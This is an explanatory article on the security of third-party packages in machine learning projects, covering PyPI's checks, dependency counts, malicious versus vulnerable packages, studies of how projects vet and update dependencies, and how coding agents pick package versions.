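# Untrusted third-party code in machine learning pipelines

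## What does it mean for a machine learning project to rely on third-party code?

Third-party code is software that people outside a project wrote and that the project runs as part of its own program. Most of the code that runs in a machine learning project is third-party, including routines for handling arrays, splitting up text, driving graphics chips and drawing progress bars. Developers share such code as packages, which are bundles of reusable code published under a name and a version number for others to install. An installed package runs with the same access to files, passwords and models as the team's own code, and usually nobody on the team has read it.

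### From a list of names to a running job

In a small machine learning project, a developer might train a model to sort customer emails into complaints and everything else. The project folder holds the emails, a training script and a text file, conventionally named `requirements.txt`, that lists two packages, `torch` and `transformers`. The first is PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks. The second is Transformers, a library of ready-made model designs from the company Hugging Face. Both are dependencies, meaning packages that the project needs to run, and they are direct dependencies because the project itself names them.

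The developer types `pip install -r requirements.txt`. Pip, the usual installer for Python, fetches packages from a package registry, a public download service. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index. According to the tutorial site Agilearn, pip looks up the package on PyPI, downloads the file that best suits the machine, compares the file's checksum (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the one PyPI lists, and installs it. This comparison catches a file corrupted during download, but not a harmful upload, whose checksum will still match.

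When the developer in the example installs PyTorch and Transformers, pip also installs the packages those two need, the packages those need in turn, and so on. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, gives as typical examples NumPy (array arithmetic), tokenizers (text splitting), requests (web requests) and tqdm (progress bars). It counts 305 direct and transitive dependencies for Transformers, apparently including some that only Transformers' own developers need. The developer in the example chose two packages and has probably never seen the list of the others. That is normal, according to *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019), an essay by Cox, the Google engineer who led development of the Go programming language.

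The two lines also gave no version numbers, so pip installs the newest release of each package that is compatible with the rest. Someone who runs the same command next week may get different code. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns of this and recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a cryptographic hash of its file. A version number alone does not fully determine which files pip installs, because a release can contain several files for different machines, and until July 2026 a publisher could add another file to a release that was years old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced the end of this practice but told users not to rely on the new behaviour yet. Publishers cannot replace an existing file, because PyPI never accepts the same filename twice, even if the owner deletes the project and someone recreates it.

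When the developer starts the training script, its first lines import the packages, and importing a Python package runs code inside it. Some packages run code even earlier, during installation. The job runs for hours on a machine that holds the emails, a key to the company's cloud storage and the half-trained model. Gao and colleagues point out that any imported Python package can read and change the whole program's memory, so the progress bar has the same access as PyTorch. A larger team has a pipeline, a series of steps run on several machines to prepare the data and then train, test and serve the model. Any of those machines may install packages separately.

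A project also depends on machines that its developer never sees. Many packages reach PyPI through a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes a project's releases. A build pipeline has permission to publish, and it installs packages too. So the email project depends on whatever tools the progress bar's maintainers use to release it, and no `requirements.txt` lists those tools. *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2025) calls the dependency graph only the most visible part of the supply chain. The rest is the people who have access to each project or might get it later, and the computers the files pass through.

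### What "trust" amounts to

Nobody judges whether third-party code can be trusted at the moment it is installed. Pip installs whatever PyPI serves under the requested name, and the operating system then lets that code do anything the user who started it is allowed to do.

In practice, the developer relies on the right people controlling the name. This gives some protection because, according to PyPI's *Common questions*, only accounts that a project's owners have approved can upload releases to it, so a stranger cannot publish a new release of `numpy`. But control of a name can pass to someone else. An owner can hand it to a helpful volunteer. A thief can steal a publishing credential, the secret or authorisation that lets a person or a build pipeline upload releases. If an owner deletes a project, PyPI frees the name for any other user to register. Pip prints no warning in any of these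 cases.

Before a release goes public, PyPI checks the account, the project name, and the file's size and format. The publisher needs two-factor login and a verified email address, which can't be a disposable one. A new project cannot take a name that belongs to Python's standard library or is too easily confused with an existing project. PyPI also bans some names outright, including `requirements.txt`, because people often forget the `-r` in the command above and would otherwise install whatever a prankster or attacker had uploaded under that name. Files have a default size limit of 100 MiB and must conform to the packaging standards. One recent check, described in PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025), rejects archives built so that different installers would unpack different contents from the same file.

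None of these checks covers what the code does when it runs. PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits active malware, but a publisher who intends to steal cloud keys will ignore it. PyPI also doesn't hold uploads for review before people can install them. A participant in the Python forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* said that an upload can be installed almost immediately, with no staging area in between.

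The search for harmful code therefore happens after publication. Outside researchers scan new packages, users can press a button to report one, and PyPI can quarantine a project or a single release so that nobody can install it. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). That is fast for a small team, but these times don't include how long a package was available before anyone noticed the problem.

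Volume is a large part of the reason registries don't inspect packages before publishing them. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, roughly 360 a day, and by April 2026 it reported 700 to 800 a day. Publishers also uploaded 3.9 million files in 2025, more than 10,000 a day, mostly for existing projects. OpenSourceMalware, a site that covers malicious packages, cites an engineer at GitHub, which runs the JavaScript registry npm, as saying that even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day.

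Npm announced in July 2026 that it would scan for malware before publication anyway, so the obstacle is not absolute. Python developers have discussed something similar in the forum thread *Pre-Pep*, where one participant expected a scan to take no more than five to ten minutes. Since November 2026, PyPI project pages have also had a security tab that shows where release files came from (PyPI, 2026). It is useful to know that a file came from the usual build pipeline, but this does not show that the file is harmless, and pip users who never open the page will not see the tab.

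### An accident and an attack

"Untrusted" covers two dangers that both arrive through third-party code but otherwise have little in common. A vulnerable dependency contains an accidental flaw that an attacker could use, while a malicious package contains harmful code that somebody put there on purpose. An attack that reaches its victims through a component they install is called a supply-chain attack. Cox calls the two dangers "distinct problems with distinct potential solutions."

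The 2019 essay gives two good examples from outside machine learning. One began on March 7, 2017, when the maintainers of Apache Struts, a package for building web applications, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax received a warning the next day and ran two scans, but both missed a group of its public servers. Attackers found those servers on May 13 and over the next two months took personal details of 148 million people. Equifax was breached because it was running an old version of Struts, not because anyone had planted anything in the package.

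In the other case, someone added hidden code to event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, to steal Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet app. Nobody discovered it for two and a half months, until November 2018. Hash checks stopped the attacker from altering the existing version 3.3.5, so users who stayed on it were safe. The attacker instead published 3.3.6 and waited for people to upgrade, which, as Cox notes, they did without looking closely at the changes.

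Flaws and malicious releases call for opposite responses, so a policy of "always update" or "never update" addresses only one of the two dangers. A team should install new releases quickly to fix flaws, since attacks can follow soon after a flaw is announced. Forensic investigators found that someone had already used the Struts flaw on Equifax's servers three days after its announcement. But a team should also let others try new releases first, in case they are malicious. PyPI recommends holding back new releases for a few days and acknowledges that this delays security patches, which then need a way to bypass the delay.

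Accidental flaws and malicious packages are also detected differently. When researchers disclose a flaw, they publish the affected versions, and a scanner can compare that list with what a project has installed. The flaw may do no harm if the project never calls the faulty function or never feeds it hostile input. A malicious package can do harm without anyone else exploiting it, and scanners have no entry to match until someone exposes it. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, maintains records of known malicious packages, with identifiers that begin with MAL, and scanners can read these alongside ordinary advisories.

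Vulnerable and malicious dependencies differ most in the clean-up they require. Updating a vulnerable dependency fixes the problem if no attacker has already exploited it. After removing a malicious package, the team still has a machine that has run the attacker's code, and must assume that someone else now has any keys that were on it.

### Fifty years of the same worry

These risks predate machine learning. In 1974, a US Air Force review of Multics, an early shared operating system, described how someone could hide a "trap door" in it and discussed sending the altered software to customers as an update, using forged stationery. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the idea and built a version of it.

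In the Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates source code into a program a machine can run. Thompson first changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot this change, so Thompson added another that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete every trace of them from the source code. The compiler already in use would still produce infected compilers from clean source, and those would produce infected login programs. Thompson called the change a Trojan horse rather than a bug because it was deliberate.

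Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, that rules out nearly all software in use today, and it doesn't help the developer with the two-line file. Cox asks, more practically, what reasons people have for trusting the code they use. Companies once bought their operating systems and compilers from known suppliers, under contract. Early open-source projects had no contracts, but they were few and large and had reputations to lose. Then installers like pip and npm made adding a package almost effortless, and developers began to publish and depend on eight-line packages from unknown authors. Cox concludes that "we are trusting more code with less justification for doing so." The later article adds that attackers rarely need anything as clever as Thompson's compiler, since the one behind event-stream simply asked whether the author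 wanted someone to take over.

In 2023, OWASP, a non-profit for software security, drafted a list of the ten main security issues of machine learning systems. The sixth entry, on supply-chain attacks, gives the underlying weakness as "Relying on untrusted third-party code." In OWASP's (2023) example, an attacker modifies a package such as NumPy, uploads it to PyPI and waits for a large organisation to install it. The example leaves out the difficult step of getting the package accepted and installed. PyPI does not accept new `numpy` releases from strangers, so the attacker first needs a convincing lookalike name, a stolen credential or a place among the maintainers. The entry's advice also does not separate accidental flaws from malicious code. It recommends regular updates to patch flaws but does not mention that malicious releases usually arrive as updates.

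People often describe the weakness as easy to exploit but hard to detect. These two claims need separate evidence, because OWASP's entry warns that such an attack "can go unnoticed for a long time" but also labels detectability "Easy".

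## Why do machine learning projects take in so many packages?

Machine learning tools are built on one another, so a project that installs one also installs everything that tool depends on. This is the best-documented reason for the long package lists, though not the only one. The best-known figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who count 305 dependencies for Transformers and 14 for the web package Requests, and conclude that Transformers adds 20 times more potential entry points for an attacker. Package lists are often shorter than the figure of 305 suggests.

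### What the 305 includes

A Python package can have optional dependencies, sorted into named groups, which pip installs only if a user asks for them. The documentation of Setuptools, a tool for building packages, describes a package with optional PDF support. Users who ask for `Package-A[PDF]` get two additional packages.

Transformers has many optional dependencies. IBM's *transformers-5.1.0 metadata and description* lists nine required packages and 29 optional groups. Even PyTorch is optional. Other groups cover audio, video, Japanese text and the tools Hugging Face's developers use to test and tidy their code. For the slightly newer release 5.4.0, PyPI Stats' *transformers* page lists 72 different optional packages, nine of which are the testing tool pytest and its add-ons.

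Gao and colleagues don't name the tool they counted with or say whether it included optional groups, but it almost certainly did. It is hard to see how nine required packages could lead to 305 without these groups. The figure of 14 for requests also suggests that they were included, since the metadata for requests on Searchfox, a code-search site, lists only four required packages, and Gao and colleagues say that the 14 applies "even at the development time".

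An ordinary install is much smaller. On PyPI, Hugging Face recommends installing `transformers[torch]`, which adds PyTorch, a helper package called Accelerate, and their dependencies. One user's 2024 list of exact package versions, posted on Hugging Face, has 17 packages alphabetically between certifi and safetensors. The developer with the email project probably has a few dozen packages rather than 305. The others still matter a little, because Transformers' own developers run them.

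The comparison with other kinds of software is more reliable, because optional dependency groups presumably inflate the counts on both sides. Gao and colleagues also counted dependencies for Python packages from the 50 most popular machine learning projects and the 50 most popular Linux projects on GitHub. The machine learning packages had many more, and none of the Linux packages had over 150. But these are all unusually popular projects, and Transformers is the extreme case among them.

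### Counting whole projects

Python packages generally have short dependency lists. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, worked out the dependencies of 50 popular packages from each of ten registries. The Python packages, which included machine learning libraries, averaged 4.2 direct and 6.1 transitive dependencies, or about 10 in all. Packages from npm averaged 84, and Java packages from Maven Central averaged 80. The npm figure isn't a fair comparison because it includes packages that only developers need, but the Java figure covers only what a program needs to compile and run. Python's way of handling packages therefore isn't why machine learning projects have long dependency lists.

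A machine learning project uses many packages, and each can bring in dependencies of its own. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 52 open-source language models for import statements. They found 482 different packages, of which 94 come with Python as part of its standard library and 388 come from outside. The average repository imports 39 packages, counting the standard library. These figures exclude transitive dependencies, because import statements show only the packages that a repository's own code uses directly.

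The number of extra packages varies by project. In an example from *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), an AI coding agent wrote a small machine learning project and listed three packages for it: scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib. The code also needed NumPy, which the agent had not listed. The researchers recorded what the program loaded as it ran and counted 52 packages, including one for time zones and another for parsing expressions. This is a single project and not an average, but its three-line list would look normal to most developers.

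In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) built a model system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering every step from collecting data to serving a model. The projects list 4,664 packages as dependencies, and following the transitive dependencies through six registries gives 11,508. The dependencies contain nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves.

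Most teams won't run all 48 projects, so the total of 11,508 probably overstates what one team depends on. More than half of the projects' own code, and most of their transitive dependencies, are not for machine learning but for shared infrastructure that any large online service would need, such as containers, logging and monitoring.

Containers, which package a program with the system software it needs, also show how much the number of dependencies depends on the setting. The package index ecosyste.ms lists container images that include Transformers and have from 120 to 883 dependencies. Hugging Face built the one with 883 for testing on graphics chips. These totals probably include operating-system packages, so 305 is too high for an ordinary Python install but not for a whole machine.

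### Where the packages come from

Researchers have measured two of the causes, layering and connector libraries, fairly directly. The evidence for the other causes is indirect, and for fast-changing methods and reused research code it consists mostly of argument.

The layers start with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics chips. PyTorch uses CUDA, and the model designs in Transformers run on PyTorch. Training tools such as Axolotl and serving tools such as vLLM reuse those designs. Each layer saves the people working above it a lot of work and brings its own dependencies.

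Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 language-model packages on PyPI and npm and found 28,704 dependencies between them. The deepest chain has nine levels, but most chains are short, and 85% of the packages depend on no more than one other package in the map. A typical package builds on a few large packages rather than on a long chain. The map covers only packages that the researchers classed as related to language models, so real dependency lists are longer.

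Connector libraries, which join a program to outside services, are the largest group on the map. Hu and colleagues classify 3,165 packages, or 23% of the total, as "LLM Gateway" packages, which pass requests between applications and language models. Another 11% are orchestration frameworks, which string several steps together. A connector is more useful the more services it supports, and each service tends to have its own client package. `langflow-nightly` has 19 dependencies in the map, the most of any PyPI package. Optional dependency groups can limit how many packages a user installs. Transformers, for example, has one for Amazon's SageMaker service, which people who don't use SageMaker can leave out. Hu and colleagues did not measure how many packages connectors add to a typical project.

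Conflicting version requirements make a list of packages hard to change more than they make it long. Pip can install only one version of a package in an environment (a self-contained set of installed packages). *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) gives the example of a project that uses packages A and B, which both depend on D. If A accepts version 1.5 of D or later and B accepts 1.7 or later, pip can install 1.7. If A accepted only versions below 1.7, no version of D would satisfy both. To find a compatible set, pip picks versions, checks them, and tries others when it finds a conflict. It may have to try every possible combination.

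Conflicts like this can arise in many places. Hu and colleagues found 35,667 "diamonds", in which two packages share a dependency and are both used by the same package further along, and 619 loops, in which packages depend on each other in a circle. Some version limits are also narrow. Transformers 5.1.0, for example, accepts only versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 of the `tokenizers` package. A team whose training and serving tools need different versions has to give each tool its own environment and maintain two overlapping lists of packages. This probably happens often, but none of these studies measured it.

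Packages such as PyTorch and TensorFlow contain code precompiled for particular processors and graphics chips, and some of these builds come from outside PyPI. PyTorch, for instance, publishes its nightly test builds on its own index. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how an attacker exploited this in late 2022 by giving a malicious PyPI package the same name as one of the nightly build's dependencies. Users who let pip search both indexes got the malicious one from PyPI.

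Compiled packages also depend on outside code that a count of Python packages misses. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) traced flaws in TensorFlow to libraries including SQLite (a database), curl (file transfers) and libjpeg (images). Even Cesarano and Monperrus left out graphics drivers, and for projects in C and C++ they counted only direct dependencies. The usual totals are therefore too low, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the excess comes from supporting graphics chips.

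The speed of the field could also lead projects to take in more packages. Gao and colleagues name "regular paradigmatic changes" as one reason machine learning is hard to secure. A new method often arrives as a new package, and a team that wants to try the method this week won't wait for someone to review the package. The researchers cited here have not measured this effect.

Existing packages change quickly. Between releases 5.1.0 and 5.4.0, Transformers replaced one of its nine required packages, `typer-slim`, with `typer`. By May 20, 2026, Transformers had reached 5.9.0, according to CERN's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026) page. Liu and colleagues found that the packages with known flaws in their sample had a median of 155 versions. Each new version of a package that a project already depends on brings in new code, and it can add dependencies that the old version lacked.

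Reused research code is the least documented cause. Researchers write code to get a result, and a company may later build a product on the same repository. In Liu and colleagues' sample, only 30 of the 52 repositories had a file listing their dependencies. Those files had about 12 entries on average, although the average repository imports 39 packages. Standard-library packages explain part of the difference, but a team that takes over such a repository may still have to work out the full list, and it is easier to keep every package from the machine where the code last worked.

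Some evidence suggests that teams do this. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found systematic bloat (installed software that the program doesn't need) in both the operating-system and Python packages of machine learning containers. However, this finding doesn't show that the bloat came from research code.

Maintainers may also reject proposals to remove packages. Gao and colleagues describe two proposals to make PyTorch stop requiring `fsspec`, for file access, and `networkx`, for working with graphs. The proposer said the aim was to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, but PyTorch's maintainers rejected both. One maintainer saw little value in removing `fsspec`, because it is small and many users need it anyway. The maintainer may well have been right about `fsspec`, but the same reasoning can justify keeping every package on a long list.

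### A few packages under nearly everything

Most packages in these lists are rare, and a small share are common. Liu and colleagues found that 60.1% of their 482 packages appear in only one of the 52 repositories, and 11% appear in more than ten. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, is 0.63 on a scale from 0 (every package is equally common) to 1 (one package gets all the use).

That coefficient covers more than third-party code, because it includes standard-library modules such as `json` and `os`, which nearly every Python program uses. Even without those modules, teams share a small core of packages and each adds unusual ones of its own. About 290 packages appear in only one repository. If all 94 standard-library packages were among them, at least 196 of the 388 third-party packages, or half, would be too.

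In the map by Hu and colleagues, 1,891 packages depend directly on OpenAI's client package, `openai`, 1,864 on pandas and 1,043 on Transformers. The five packages with the most direct dependents account for 37.3% of all downstream chains. A problem in `openai` could reach about 2,485 other packages through direct and indirect dependencies.

Dependencies are even more concentrated across PyPI as a whole. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulated how changes in a package's maintenance affect the packages that depend on it. In the simulation, 0.1% of packages accounted for about 80% of the total effect. The simulation covered maintenance, not attacks, but a malicious release would spread through the same dependencies.

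Concentration makes defence easier in one way, since careful work on a few packages protects many users. But as the same paper notes, even a small set of important packages can have many maintainers, so many people may still need help or watching.

### What the count does to the risk

A longer list gives an attacker more places to start, and a simple formula shows how quickly that adds up. Let p be the chance that any one package turns malicious within a year. The chance that it stays clean is then 1 − p. If the packages are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them stay clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one turns malicious is:

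1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the chance is 1.4% with 14 packages and about 26% with 305. The table also includes the 52-package project above and two other values of p.

| Packages (n) | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 52 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 41% |
| 305 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |

When the results are small, they are close to n times p, so doubling the number of packages roughly doubles the risk. The choice of p matters just as much as the count, and 0.001 is only an assumption. Mahon and colleagues counted 627,810 projects on PyPI. If p were 0.001 for each of them, about 630 existing projects would turn malicious every year. PyPI's 2,000 or so malware reports in 2025 can't be used to check this estimate, because they also cover packages that were malicious from their first upload.

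A malicious release can harm a project only if the project installs it during the hours or days it is available. The chance of being harmed is therefore lower than the chance that some package on the project's list turns malicious.

The bigger problem is that packages are not independent. Hugging Face makes Transformers and three of its nine required packages: `huggingface-hub`, `tokenizers` and `safetensors`. An attacker with the right access at Hugging Face might be able to publish harmful releases of all four.

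Suppose that 305 packages belong to 50 owners with about six packages each, and that each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing a publishing credential that covers them all. The chance of at least one bad package falls from 26% to about 5%, but a lost credential turns about six packages malicious together. The average number of bad packages per year is about 0.3 in both cases. The formula doesn't capture that shared control makes incidents rarer but larger.

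Packages with different owners can still be exposed to the same attack if they share build tools. Cesarano and Monperrus cite LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in its build pipeline to publish a backdoored release. If all 305 projects used the same build tool, and that tool had its own one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised each year, it would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of at least one compromise. But a compromise of that tool could expose all 305 projects at once.

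Packages also differ in p. A popular package is a better target because one malicious release reaches many machines. PyPI Stats records about 125 million downloads of Transformers in a month, or roughly 170,000 an hour, though many of those are automated systems fetching it repeatedly. But more people also look at popular packages. In Liu and colleagues' data, fixed flaws were in projects with a median of 63,144 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), against 13,079 for unfixed flaws. Those flaws were accidental, so the figures are only weak evidence of how quickly people would notice a deliberate attack.

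It isn't clear which effect is larger. A stolen credential for PyTorch would be far more valuable to a thief than one for a package that a single repository uses, but the theft would probably be discovered sooner. Most projects install some packages of each kind, and the formula uses the same p for all of them.

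## How well do these projects check and update what they install?

Teams that build machine learning software seldom discuss vetting the packages they install, and many of their dependency files list versions with publicly known flaws. The evidence on known flaws is fairly good because advisories and updates leave public records. Nobody records whether a team read a package's code before installing it, so researchers have studied contributors' discussions instead.

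### What contributors discuss

Gao and colleagues collected 549,635 issues (bug reports and questions) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular projects under GitHub's deep learning topic. For comparison, they collected another 302,033 from the 50 most popular Linux projects.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared each discussion with a list of safeguards against supply-chain attacks, with instructions to flag any discussion that might be relevant. GPT-4 then gave each flagged discussion a yes or no for each safeguard. Two security researchers also labelled 200 pull requests by hand. Measured against their labels, the models found 97.8% of the relevant items, and 78.9% of the items the models selected were relevant.

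Those accuracy figures may not hold for the full collection. A score of 97.8% requires at least 45 relevant items, but the models marked fewer than 5% of discussions as relevant in 47 of the 50 machine learning projects, so a random sample of 200 would contain about ten at most. The researchers may have sampled mainly from discussions the models had already marked as relevant, or counted each safeguard separately. Comparisons between projects are safer to rely on than the percentages, because the same models sorted every project's discussions.

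The table shows how many of the 50 machine learning projects had at least ten discussions of each safeguard. It covers the five most discussed safeguards and the five least discussed.

| Safeguard | Projects |
|---|---|
| Pinning versions | 21 |
| Catching mistyped package names | 19 |
| Rules for resolving dependencies | 18 |
| Removing unused dependencies | 14 |
| Reproducible builds | 11 |
| Secure authentication | 8 |
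| A dedicated build service | 8 |
| Isolating code in a sandbox | 6 |
| A process for vetting packages | 2 |
| Registering lookalike names before attackers do | 0 |

Projects adopt even the popular safeguards mostly for reasons other than security. Gao and colleagues read some of the discussions and found that most contributors wanted their software to work reliably. A team that pins NumPy to reproduce last month's experiment also keeps out a malicious new release, but only incidentally. Vetting offers no similar reliability benefit, which may be why only two projects discussed it ten times.

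The threshold of ten leaves out some activity in small projects. One tutorial repository, ML-From-Scratch, had only 105 discussions, five of them relevant, so it could hardly have appeared in the table. Discussion is also an imperfect measure of practice, because a maintainer can pin every version without discussing it.

Foundational frameworks had a lower share of relevant discussions than the applications built on them. The share was 0.9% for Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and 4.3% for PyTorch Lightning, which organises training code on top of PyTorch. Both projects had between 17,000 and 19,000 discussions, so size doesn't explain the difference. PyTorch's share was 1.4%, TensorFlow's was 1.8% and Transformers' was 3.1%.

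PyTorch's low share of relevant discussions shows less emphasis on the subject, but not necessarily less effort. It had 1,668 relevant discussions, more than twice PyTorch Lightning's 743, but it also had about 118,000 discussions of other things. A framework that has to support many kinds of hardware attracts many bug reports unrelated to packages.

The machine learning and Linux groups were similar. In both, most projects had a low share and a few stood out, reaching up to 14.0% in machine learning and 12.8% in the Linux group. Gao and colleagues find the similarity worrying because they think machine learning projects face additional risks and need a higher standard. But the result counts against the idea that machine learning developers are unusually careless.

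Maintainers merged most of the security-related pull requests they closed, roughly 75% to 90% in most of the machine learning projects. The rate was 84% for Transformers, 64% for PyTorch and 60% for Keras. The study doesn't give each project's merge rate for all pull requests, which would help in interpreting these figures.

### Known flaws and how long they last

Liu and colleagues looked up the packages used by the 52 language-model repositories they studied in the security company Snyk's database and found 890 known flaws. Half of the flaws went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months.

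Liu and colleagues suggest that fewer people scrutinise the packages behind language models. TensorFlow may instead explain part of the gap, because many old flaws can also come to light at once when someone finally looks hard. TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible account for 71% of the 890 flaws. In 2021 alone, researchers disclosed 200 flaws in TensorFlow. Google had released it in November 2015, so any of those flaws that dated from the first release would have been five or six years old.

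Package maintainers released a fix before disclosure for 68.9% of the flaws and after disclosure for another 28%, with a median delay of 25 days. The other 3.1% had no fix. For nearly all the flaws, then, it was up to the projects using the packages to install the fix.

Liu and colleagues report that 75.8% of the repositories with dependency files accepted at least one vulnerable version. This matches the 25 out of 33 repositories in their detailed results, but elsewhere they say that only 30 repositories had such files, and no whole number out of 30 gives 75.8%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 25 is right and the total was 30, the share would be 83%, so most of these repositories accepted a vulnerable version whichever total is correct.

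The 75.8% figure is weaker evidence of what is running on people's machines. A file that allows version 4.0 or later of a package counts as vulnerable if 4.1 has a known flaw, even though pip would normally install a much newer release. Of the version ranges in these files, 28.5% allowed a vulnerable version. Exact pins are better evidence because pip has to install the version they name, and 19.8% of them named a vulnerable one. StarCoder, a language model for programming, pinned vulnerable versions of tqdm and Transformers.

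An attacker may not be able to reach a flaw even if it is installed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether any repository called the faulty code. The most common type, denial of service (262 of the 890 flaws), lets an attacker crash a program or tie it up. This matters much less for a researcher training a model on a private machine with trusted data than for a public service that accepts input from strangers.

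Liu and colleagues found that only nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%) had merged a pull request that dealt with a vulnerability. Of the 100 such pull requests, 79 upgraded a dependency. Liu and colleagues identified them by searching the repositories' history for words such as "security" and "CVE" (the public catalogue of known flaws), then checking the results by hand. The search would have missed upgrades with titles like "bump versions", so 17.3% is probably too low, but it is still far below the share of repositories that listed a flawed version.

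Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the clean release, though the slowest took 502 days. This median could mislead readers because it leaves out the other 43 repositories, which never upgraded. It also mostly describes popular projects, because the number of these pull requests rose almost in step with a repository's stars.

### What other repository studies found

Developers also report problems with outdated packages. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025) followed links from models on Hugging Face to the models' code on GitHub. They used keywords and a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 security discussions from more than two million, then analysed 753 by hand. Insecure dependencies came up in 24% of the 753. The most frequent complaint about them was an outdated package with a known flaw. Other complaints concerned packages from unvetted personal repositories,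 and one user's antivirus program had found a trojan in a downloaded dependency.

An even more common topic, in 35% of the discussions, was software that crashed or misbehaved because its parts were incompatible. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a security problem, which is a generous definition. But the finding suggests why teams put off updates, since an upgrade can break the training script immediately, while a known flaw might never cause trouble.

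Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions referred to an entry in the CVE catalogue, so a team that watches only official advisories will miss most of what other developers are complaining about. These figures don't measure how many flaws the catalogue omits, because many of the other discussions did not involve actual vulnerabilities.

The number of known flaws depends heavily on which packages researchers include. Hu and colleagues found only 180 in their map of language-model packages, compared with the 890 above, because they left out flaws in packages that weren't specific to language models. Critical flaws could reach an average of 142 packages two steps down the dependency chain and 238 at the third, and a flaw in Transformers could reach more than 1,300. These figures count packages connected to a flawed one by a chain of dependencies, whether or not the flaw affects them.

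In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) drew on 854 machine learning repositories and also found denial of service among the most frequent types of flaw. They list TensorFlow and the image library Pillow among the dependencies behind the most severe flaws. The list also includes the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim, so it seems to describe whole machines and not just the Python packages a project chose.

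Two studies used Scorecard, an automated tool from OpenSSF that rates a repository's security practices from 0 to 10. In *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026), research software had a median score of 2.9, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. The study covers research software of every kind, but a lot of machine learning code begins as research.

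The other study, *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), cites an analysis in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 for maintenance, which OpenSSF Scorecard judges from recent activity. Some of these packages may be finished rather than abandoned. But if someone finds a flaw in an abandoned package, even careful users will have no fixed release to install.

Teams seem no more careful with downloaded models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found 3,757 publicly flagged models in use on GitHub. It found no sign in the common usage patterns that developers checked where the models came from.

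### When a coding agent picks the version

Often the developer no longer chooses the version. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, may choose it instead. How well it chooses depends largely on whether it looks the version up or relies on memory.

Language models often choose package versions with known flaws when they rely on memory. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions, asking them to write a version number next to each package they imported. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks included at least one version with a known flaw. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaw had become public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the cutoffs do not fully explain the choices.

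These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary packages, because the researchers only used packages with at least one recorded flaw. The models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were current in early 2026 and have since had successors. They tended to choose the same versions. Of the version numbers they gave for NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. If many developers accept such suggestions, a flaw in one old release can end up in many new projects.

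Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version numbers from an outside source helped a lot. The models also behaved differently when they had to write a `requirements.txt` file. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of packages in comments but only 6% in the file. When a package has no version listed, pip is left to install the newest release.

The newest release can also have known flaws. In the `requirements.txt` test, GPT-5.4 named a version about 176 times, and Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release from February 2026 wherever it named none. Of the 1,000 tasks, 281 involved a version with a known flaw, so at least about 105 of them must have involved a newest release, perhaps because no fix existed or because the database didn't record it.

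Agents with package tools do much better, at least in Python. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 small tasks across six package systems. Each agent did every task three times. A version counted as stale if the agent's request ruled out the newest release. In runs that used the expected package, Claude requested a stale version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. Neither agent requested a stale version of a PyPI package, in 21 and 23 runs respectively.

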